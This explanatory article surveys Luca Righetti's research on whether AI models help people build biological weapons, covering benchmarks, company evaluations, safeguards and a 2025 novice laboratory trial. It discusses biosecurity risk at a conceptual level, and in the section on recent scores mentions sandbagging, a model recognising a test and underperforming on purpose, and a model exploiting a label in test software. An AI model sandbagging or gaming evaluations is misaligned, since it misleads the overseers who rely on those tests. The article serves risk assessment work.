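# Luca Righetti on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

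## Luca Righetti and the question of AI uplift

Luca Righetti is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, who studies whether AI models make it easier for people to build biological weapons. Righetti has written since 2024 about the tests that AI companies run on this question, and helped to lead the largest public laboratory experiment on it. Righetti holds that the AI models of mid-2025 gave people without laboratory training little measurable help in completing laboratory work. In an early-2026 post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Righetti wrote that this result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and that several people revised their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". Righetti does not extend the finding beyond the experiment, which tested one generation of models with one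 kind of user and does not show what later models can do for a beginner or what any model can do for a trained scientist.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They concluded that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that a new experiment could find more benefit, but they base this prediction on transcripts, not on measurements of people doing lab work.

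### Career and interests

Righetti's employers matter here because some of them funded or produced the evidence discussed. GovAI's staff page, *Luca Righetti*, lists earlier posts at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the British government's Office for AI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Righetti was still at Open Philanthropy in October 2024, when *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024) examined how OpenAI had tested a new model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The essay dealt mainly with three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring AI models and comparing them with people. Open Philanthropy had funded two of them, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, as Righetti disclosed in footnotes. The funding does not seem to have made Righetti much more favourable to the tests, since the same essay expressed doubt that Cloning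 Scenarios has much bearing on weapons risk.

In 2025 GovAI published Righetti's attempt to estimate risk from test results. The paper on the laboratory experiment followed in February 2026, with Righetti as joint senior author and METR as the listed affiliation. Righetti is now a Senior Research Fellow at GovAI, a post also listed on METR's page, *Luca Righetti*. A profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, *Luca Righetti*, also lists Righetti as a collaborator at METR and a Senior Advisor at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run a forecasting survey for Righetti's 2025 report. Righetti is also second author of a larger survey of experts, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Righetti's views on how much weight the laboratory experiment and the forecasts deserve are therefore views on work Righetti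 helped to produce.

Two of the experiment's funders, the industry body Frontier Model Forum and the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Uplift is a comparison

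Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other existing tools alone. Researchers can't measure it by reading a model's answers, because a model may give alarming information that any search engine would have found in a minute, or correct information that the user doesn't know how to use.

The comparison can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 people in 100 complete a task using the internet alone and 8 in 100 complete it using AI as well. AI has doubled the success rate, adding 4 percentage points. If the rates were 40 and 80 in 100 instead, AI would still double the success rate, but it would add 40 percentage points, so ten times as many extra people would succeed.

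Danger usually depends on how many more people succeed, which percentage points reflect better than ratios. Righetti (2025) therefore sets a warning level in percentage points in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, while Hong and colleagues mostly report ratios. Converting between the two requires the baseline, the success rate without AI, and specialists used to disagree widely about what that was for beginners. Righetti gives the new baseline as one of two reasons the experiment was worth running, because it will help people interpret a later study that finds a gain of, say, 15 points.

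A small gain from AI also doesn't show that the risk is low, since uplift can be zero either because nobody can do the task or because everybody can do it without AI. A reader of Righetti's August 2024 essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, asked what would follow if the groups with and without AI both did well. Righetti replied that this would be bad, but that AI would then be "not counterfactual" because people could do the dangerous thing anyway, and safeguards on AI models would probably not reduce the risk.

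Some researchers use "uplift" more strictly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, uses "real uplift" to mean raising an untrained person's practical skill to competence. Getting further than before but still failing does not meet that standard, though it can count as uplift under the comparative standard if the researchers chose to measure the extra progress.

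### Knowing, doing and carrying out an attack

Righetti's 2025 report distinguishes three technical barriers that currently make an attack by one person or a very small group unlikely. They would have to know which agent could cause an epidemic, have the laboratory skill to make it, and be able to plan and carry out an attack before anyone stopped them. Someone who overcomes one barrier can still fail at another, and help with one may be useless for the others. For example, being taught virology facts, however well, would not help someone who ruins every sample in the laboratory.

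Much of the argument about AI concerns the gap between knowledge and laboratory skill. Biologists work from written plans called protocols, which rarely work the first time in a new place. Righetti's August 2024 essay cites the molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis, who compares this to making meringues in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the oven and humidity differ from the recipe writer's. A model that can recall facts may not be able to adapt a protocol. Even if it can, a beginner may not know what to ask it, or may understand the answer but lack the manual skill to act on it.

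This happens in the wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and other biological material by hand. Beginners there lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Hong and colleagues point out that the usual biology benchmarks do not measure it. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar complaint in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, saying that existing tests miss the physical bottlenecks on which sceptics base their case. Epoch AI was unsure how strong that case is, and thought that experiments with people in laboratories would probably be needed to decide it.

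Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers kinds of knowledge that differ greatly in difficulty. These include muscle memory, judgement that experts could put into words but mostly don't, and knowledge divided among the members of a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn routine manual technique in days or weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They conclude that a lack of experience offers poor protection against misuse, because a dangerous outcome may not require the skills that take years to learn.

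Their distinction is useful even if one rejects their conclusion. Their evidence that people can learn quickly is mostly their own laboratory experience and the large number of students and amateurs who have acquired basic skills. Many of those people learned in schools, with a teacher to correct them, so their success is weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, which is the case that matters for this kind of attack.

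Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics and biological risk. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered pieces of information together without years of practice, whereas an AI model can. If Götting is right, some of what looked like manual experience is information that can be written down, and a model could pass it on, but not the muscle memory.

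Making a weapon and using it are separate problems too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. The cult could have killed far more, but "they didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how", said David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. Sarin is a chemical, so the case applies only partly to biological weapons, but it shows that a group can produce a weapon and still struggle to use it effectively. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well because most AI evaluations concern the design and production of a pathogen.

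### More people with known skills, or a higher ceiling

AI could make biological attacks more likely by giving specialists' skills to people who lack them. It could also let people who are already skilled do things that no one could do before. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of both malicious but otherwise average people gaining expertise and experts becoming able to destroy on a larger scale.

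Concern about the spread of known skills focuses on novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, because there are so many of them. Righetti's risk model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab biology, about 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and about 200 million others. If AI enabled another 1% of the STEM graduates to do some dangerous piece of laboratory work, that would be 200,000 people, more than all the doctorate-holders in the model. Almost none of them would want to hurt anyone, but the rare person who did would be more likely to have the means.

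"Novice" covers quite different people, however:

- Hong and colleagues admitted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields.
- The Los Alamos study took people with no wet-lab experience whatever, though all of them worked at a national laboratory.
- OpenAI's rules in 2024 referred to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology.
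- Anthropic spoke of people with "basic STEM backgrounds" when it explained why it had put extra safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4.

A finding about biology undergraduates may not hold for someone who left school at sixteen, and the undergraduates are probably easier to help.

People who worry about a higher ceiling focus on experts, meaning those with doctoral-level training in a relevant laboratory science. Experts are few, but they have already overcome the barrier that stops most novices. They can also spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has seemed more useful to trained researchers than to the participants in their own study. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology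 offered some reassurance, noting that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and biological attacks remain extremely rare.

The two worries don't match the two groups exactly, because AI can also help an expert do something already known. In its 2024 scale, OpenAI rated that kind of help "medium" risk and reserved "high" for help to people with basic training, so it treated the spread of skills as the more serious development.

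Righetti says that the laboratory experiment directly tested only novices. Studies of experts would be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti still thinks the novice result is some evidence about other threats, because a model's scores in different fields tend to rise and fall together. This inference is reasonable for models but weaker for users, because experts and novices differ largely in what they can do with the same answer.

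### What each kind of evidence measures

Righetti bases his views on written tests, a laboratory trial and forecasts. Written tests measure what a model can answer or plan on paper, and testers can repeat them quickly for every new model. Righetti values them chiefly for ruling out capabilities, since a model that clearly fails a test easier than the real task cannot do the real task. A pass is much harder to interpret, because the tests include no hands-on laboratory work and usually don't involve a novice using the model.

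A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI and compares how they do. This comes closest to measuring uplift itself. But trials are slow, and companies released four new frontier models, the most capable of their time, while Righetti's was running. The results also depend on the users' skill as well as the model. If participants are slow to learn how to get good help from AI, a trial will understate what a more practised person could achieve. For that reason, Righetti calls trials perhaps "first among equals" but not a replacement for other evidence.

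Written tests and trials don't measure how likely somebody is to attempt an attack, or how many people would die. To estimate these, Righetti asks biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, and combines their estimates with historical cases in a risk model. The results are informed opinion, and they are hard to check against real events because, by Batalis's count, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

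## What written tests and planning exercises show

In the August 2024 essay, Righetti imagines a chief executive trying to find out whether the company's new AI model is dangerous. The model does well in biology exams, but critics say it may only be repeating what anyone could look up. The company therefore asks experts to write questions that a search engine can't answer. The British government's AI Safety Institute had already done this, and found that leading models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question and full internet access. The critics reply that knowing facts is different from getting a protocol to work. A harder test would ask the model to work out why a protocol failed. FutureHouse, a start-up that builds AI for science, had made such a test, and the models of the time scored well below PhD-level researchers.

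Righetti thought a failure like that was reassuring. A model that can't find the fault when an expert describes the problem clearly is unlikely to help a beginner who doesn't know what to describe. A pass would prove much less, since a beginner would still have to follow the advice. Even if beginners did better with AI in a real laboratory, critics could reasonably say the task was easier than making a weapon, or that a terrorist would have worse equipment.

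Each time models pass a test, companies move on to a harder one, and nobody has decided what result would show real danger. Righetti warned that models might match experts on every existing test as early as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures such as pausing development. Righetti proposed agreeing in advance on a test hard enough that passing it would justify those measures, and suggested a large laboratory trial with novices.

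### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. On its scale at the time, a model was "medium" risk if it gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "high" risk if it enabled people with basic training to create one. OpenAI had promised nothing special for a medium-risk model, but it could not release a high-risk one until safeguards had brought the risk back down.

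OpenAI rated o1-preview as medium risk, reasoning that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. It was still developing a laboratory test of that claim, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti treated these as rule-out tests and checked whether each was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

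In ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's troubleshooting test, the model is given a common protocol containing an error or omission and chooses a fix from a list of answers. Righetti judged this easier than giving real laboratory help, partly because of the multiple-choice format. o1-preview scored 81%. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, although FutureHouse had published a score of about 79% for experts using Google. The model had matched the experts, possibly without internet access, so the test could not rule out that it could help people make biological weapons.

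OpenAI built the second test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It asks about practical details that people outside the field would struggle to find. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69%, against 67% for the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI again gave no expert score. Righetti pointed out that 69% might already be expert level if the test had as many faulty questions as other difficult tests do. Only 43% of the virology questions in one widely used benchmark were free of errors.

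OpenAI has since published an expert score for what appears to be the same test, in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Experts score 80% when their most common answer to each question is counted as the group's answer. In 2024, o1-preview scored below that. But pooling answers removes individual mistakes, so a single expert would probably score lower than 80%, and the gap between o1-preview and a single expert may have been small.

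Only the third test, Cloning Scenarios, showed a clear gap between the model and experts. Its questions are about the results of complicated multi-step DNA experiments, and o1-preview scored 39%, about halfway between guessing and the experts' 60%. But the test has limited relevance to weapons. FutureHouse designed it to see whether AI could help professional biologists with new research, and some weapons don't involve this kind of work, so a model could fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

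The experts had also used specialised software and broken each problem into parts, whereas o1-preview had to answer in one go. The US AI Safety Institute gave the model such software in a pilot study and saw "no clear effect" on the cloning score. Righetti still suspected that a person and a model together might do better than the model alone. In an earlier OpenAI exercise, novices had raised their scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o alone later scored about zero on what seemed to be the same questions, though OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking.

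Righetti concluded that the three tests could not show whether o1-preview was medium or high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Righetti criticized the evidence for the rating but did not claim that the model was dangerous. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for outsiders to check, which other companies mostly had not done.

A commenter who created BioLP-bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting, raised the more basic problem that tests meant to measure the same skill gave very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA but 7% on BioLP-bench, and GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. Righetti replied that BioLP-bench might be harder, since experts and o1-preview had both scored about half as high on it as on ProtocolQA. Righetti added that it would be more worrying if a model matched experts on one test but not the other.

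Comparing models with experts makes o1-preview's results consistent across the two tests, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about three-fifths of the expert score on ProtocolQA and less than a fifth on BioLP-bench. The expert scores may not be comparable, because BioLP-bench used graduate students and ProtocolQA used PhD-level scientists. A company that had run only one of the tests could have formed quite a different view of the model depending on which one it ran.

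### Scores since 2024

Righetti's warning about 2025 and 2026 proved largely right. By June 2025, Epoch AI found that models had outscored experts and come close to the maximum score on most public biology benchmarks. The main exception was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot difficult laboratory problems, often with images. Models had outscored experts there too, but still had plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI considered this test much more informative than ProtocolQA, which uses artificial errors in protocols whose correct versions anyone can look up.

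Expert virologists with internet access averaged only about 22% on the test, even though the questions came from their own specialities. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's current flagship model with its biological filters switched off scored about 61%, after SecureBio excluded the questions the model refused to answer.

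Other tests are closer. OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, show how much the picture depends on the choice of test.

| Test | Best GPT-5.6 score | Expert score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.5% | 31% (roughly the 80th percentile) |
| ProtocolQA, without answer options | 43.5% | 54% (80th percentile) |
| Gryphon test, counting refusals as correct | 84.1% | 80% (most common expert answers) |
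| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished protocols | 48.0% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The ProtocolQA result is the most interesting. o1-preview had matched experts on the multiple-choice version almost two years earlier, but when OpenAI removed the answer options, a much stronger model fell short of the expert baseline. This is partly because OpenAI now compares models with a very good expert, while FutureHouse's 79% was an average. But the multiple-choice format probably also raised the earlier model's score, in which case Righetti was right to call the 2024 test easy.

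The tests are also becoming less useful for telling new models apart. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below its predecessor on two of the four tests. OpenAI thought this might be noise, on tests where models were already scoring near the top. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra and no "distinct step change" in biological ability.

Companies have responded with harder tests, much as Righetti predicted. OpenAI now uses "High" for models that could help a novice with a known pathogen and "Critical" for those that could help an expert with a new one. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released before GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported four tests for the Critical level, which mostly require a model to predict unpublished experimental results. Astra missed the provisional threshold on all four. OpenAI admitted that choosing thresholds was difficult. It published three of them together with the first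 results, whereas Righetti had asked for tests agreed in advance. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had only one right answer.

A failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can score badly just because they refuse, so testers often use versions without the safety training. A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores on the High-level biology tests slipped slightly and mentions sandbagging as a worry, but gives no evidence that it happened there. If it did, it would undermine what looks like the safest part of Righetti's argument, the inference that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being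 tested.

### Novices working at a desk

Among studies that measure uplift itself, the largest gains have come from people answering written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had used only the internet.

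The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. In OpenAI's earlier figures for GPT-4o, by contrast, the person seemed to add a great deal. Models have since become much better at answering unaided. Zhang and colleagues took their result as a sign that the novices weren't using the models as well as they could. Better prompting might therefore raise the novices' scores further, but it might not help them in a laboratory, where a person can't just copy out the model's answer.

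Planning exercises are somewhat closer to the real problem. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran one in 2023 and found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone. In later trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic treats this as evidence that AI could plausibly help a non-expert, but acknowledges that a written plan doesn't test manual skill, access to materials or persistence.

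Outsiders cannot easily say how large a gain would be worrying. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only score. That score was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether scores could go above 100% or published the marking scheme.

### Experts working at a desk

Experts may gain more from AI than novices, although few studies compare them directly. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

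Later models produced larger effects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that PhD-level participants scored nearly twice as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent that carries out a series of steps by itself. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, and no plan was fully viable.

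Anthropic also asked specialists to rate the help given by the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

In a separate defensive exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the non-specialists', and the best non-specialist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise compares non-specialists with specialists when both use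 AI, and gives little evidence of how much AI improved either group's work. Still, seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic's testers also saw that results depended heavily on whether users could spot wrong answers. Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans, made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. It readily corrected itself when challenged. Users who knew enough to object caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. A novice could therefore write a much better plan with AI and still not know which part was wrong.

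The evidence that AI extends what experts can do is weaker. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of two leading pandemic scientists who tried to get ideas for new threats from GPT-6.2 Astra. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. The test involved only two people, who gave deliberately minimal prompts, so it can't establish what a determined expert might get from the model. But Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas.

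### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before such questions were settled. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, including filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic science background make a weapon, though Anthropic had not shown that it could. OpenAI took similar steps that summer, first with ChatGPT agent and then with GPT-5. As a precaution, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

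Epoch AI reviewed eight AI companies' tests shortly after Anthropic's decision and judged the decision largely justified. It thought the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made this plausible and that nobody could rule it out. Righetti gave feedback on the review, so it isn't a fully independent opinion.

Righetti's 2024 essays predate these decisions, but their reasoning applies. The o1-preview analysis supports the companies' first step, because a company whose model no longer fails the easy tests can't use those tests to call it safe. In the August essay, however, Righetti did not think that passing existing tests was enough to justify the most burdensome measures, such as a pause. The companies took the less burdensome step of releasing their models with filters and monitoring, and a plausible risk of mass deaths seems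 reason enough for that. Ordinary users appear to lose little, at least by OpenAI's own figures. GPT-6 Astra itself, before any separate filters, wrongly refused about 2% of harmless biology prompts.

The evidence on whether safeguards work is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. In one of SecureBio's most sensitive tests, however, versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused every request.

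More testing has not removed the doubt that led to the precaution. OpenAI still rates its newest models High in biology. Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and it applies safeguards as though the model could.

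## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

In the August 2024 essay, Righetti described the proposed laboratory trial as a "gold standard" test. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory like one in a garage. They would have to find and adapt a protocol, buy the equipment, face suppliers' checks on customers and learn the manual skills on their own. Anyone who succeeded would win a lot of money. Righetti acknowledged that the design might need to change to be safe or practical. For example, a trusted team could take over the most dangerous steps.

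The trial that Righetti helped to run a year later kept the core of this plan. Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, recruited 153 novices in the Boston area and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

### How the trial worked

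Participants attempted five tasks. They first practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. They then moved on to the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless stand-in virus that can't replicate on its own. Together, these three tasks model how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA.

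The instructions gave a goal for each task and little else. Participants had to work out a method and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask anyone for help, because the researchers had blocked email and messaging. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

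The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so the filters can't explain a small effect. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment.

The trial was easier in several ways than the test Righetti had imagined. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything. The cloning task was simpler than most real cloning, and the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to carry their own product through every step. The stand-in virus is also generally considered simpler to build than influenza. These changes made the trial much cheaper, since giving $50,000 to each of 153 people would have come to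 $7.65 million in grants alone.

The trial was easier than a real attack in most ways, but it gave participants less time. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, about four weeks of full-time work, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks between sessions. A real attacker could study at any hour and keep trying for a year. This makes a poor result less reassuring, because a test meant to rule out a risk should be easier than the real task in every way.

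### Four people against five

Nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Four were in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
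| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

So few people finished that one or two more could have changed which group came out ahead. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and the headline result would have been that AI helped slightly. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so a doubling would probably not have produced a significant difference. Active Site reasonably concludes that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect but don't show whether there was a smaller one.

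Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which includes 1, or no effect. The estimated probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little power, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

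For the three core tasks together, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was only 6.6%, so the central estimate would mean about two extra successes per 100 people, and the top of the interval about nine. Nine is still well short of the 15-point gain that Righetti gives as an example of what a later trial might find.

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, and its members succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, on a test that was more lenient because it looked only for a benefit. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, which can undo the balance that random assignment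 creates. The researchers also tested several tasks, so one might have reached significance by chance.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the same few people can put their group ahead at every step. Still, AI does seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues argue that those who get further are more likely to finish eventually. This may well be true, but the trial stopped after eight weeks and couldn't test it.

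The nine successes are a reason to worry about beginners in general, but not evidence that AI made the difference. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Righetti had wondered whether 5% of people passing the gold-standard test would be alarming enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. About 6% passed this easier version, slightly more of them without AI than with it. A few beginners can evidently learn this kind of work in eight weeks with no teacher, if they are given a laboratory.

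A much smaller experiment points the same way as the cell-culture result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

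The Los Alamos team's observations are more useful than its numbers. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model did better, but some people said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work. The team concluded that studies like this should stop pursuing statistical significance and record in detail where people get stuck. The larger trial suggests that researchers need both approaches, because they can't show that a big effect is unlikely without a fairly large trial, or explain why without detailed records.

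### Why AI did not help more

The effect was small even though the models in the trial had matched or beaten experts on many written tests. As a first explanation, Hong and colleagues point to the novices' difficulty in asking good questions and spotting bad answers. Benchmark scores don't reflect this difficulty, because experts write the questions and use technical language.

The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group came to think that AI was helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. This makes sense because the work involves handling cells without contaminating them and judging by eye whether they are healthy, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

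In the post for METR, Righetti also stresses that many participants may have been slow to learn how to get the most out of AI. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might help a model find the fault. Other companies and developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Even so, Righetti does not claim to know whether trials understate or overstate the effect of AI in the real world.

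The evidence that more skilful use of AI would have helped is weak so far. Within the AI group, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, so this result doesn't refute the idea. An experiment could settle the question by giving some participants much longer training in using AI than the four hours everyone had here.

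The most common explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues doubt that this is much of a barrier and point out that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They estimate that a beginner needs weeks to months to learn to follow a protocol's steps in order and recognise common problems, and months to years to learn to adapt a protocol to new conditions.

The trial supports them on one point better than their own examples do, because the participants had no teachers. Cell culture was expected to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. The other two core tasks support their case less, since success rates were below 20% in both groups. But participants may have failed because they ran out of time or followed a bad plan, rather than because they lacked manual skill.

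Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, looked into the last possibility by studying the cloning task. In its first step, which can be done entirely on a computer, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. One would expect AI to help most with this step because it requires no manual skill.

According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. The other 44 seemed to have started with a sound plan and failed in the lab work, which is what we would expect if the task depended on tacit knowledge.

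Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded however skilled they were.

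The conversations with the models help explain the bad plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. So part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was probably due to the models' errors.

Manual skill still matters, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly concede when they say the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%". These counts cover only the AI group, but the internet group did about equally well at cloning in the end, so its members probably made plenty of mistakes too.

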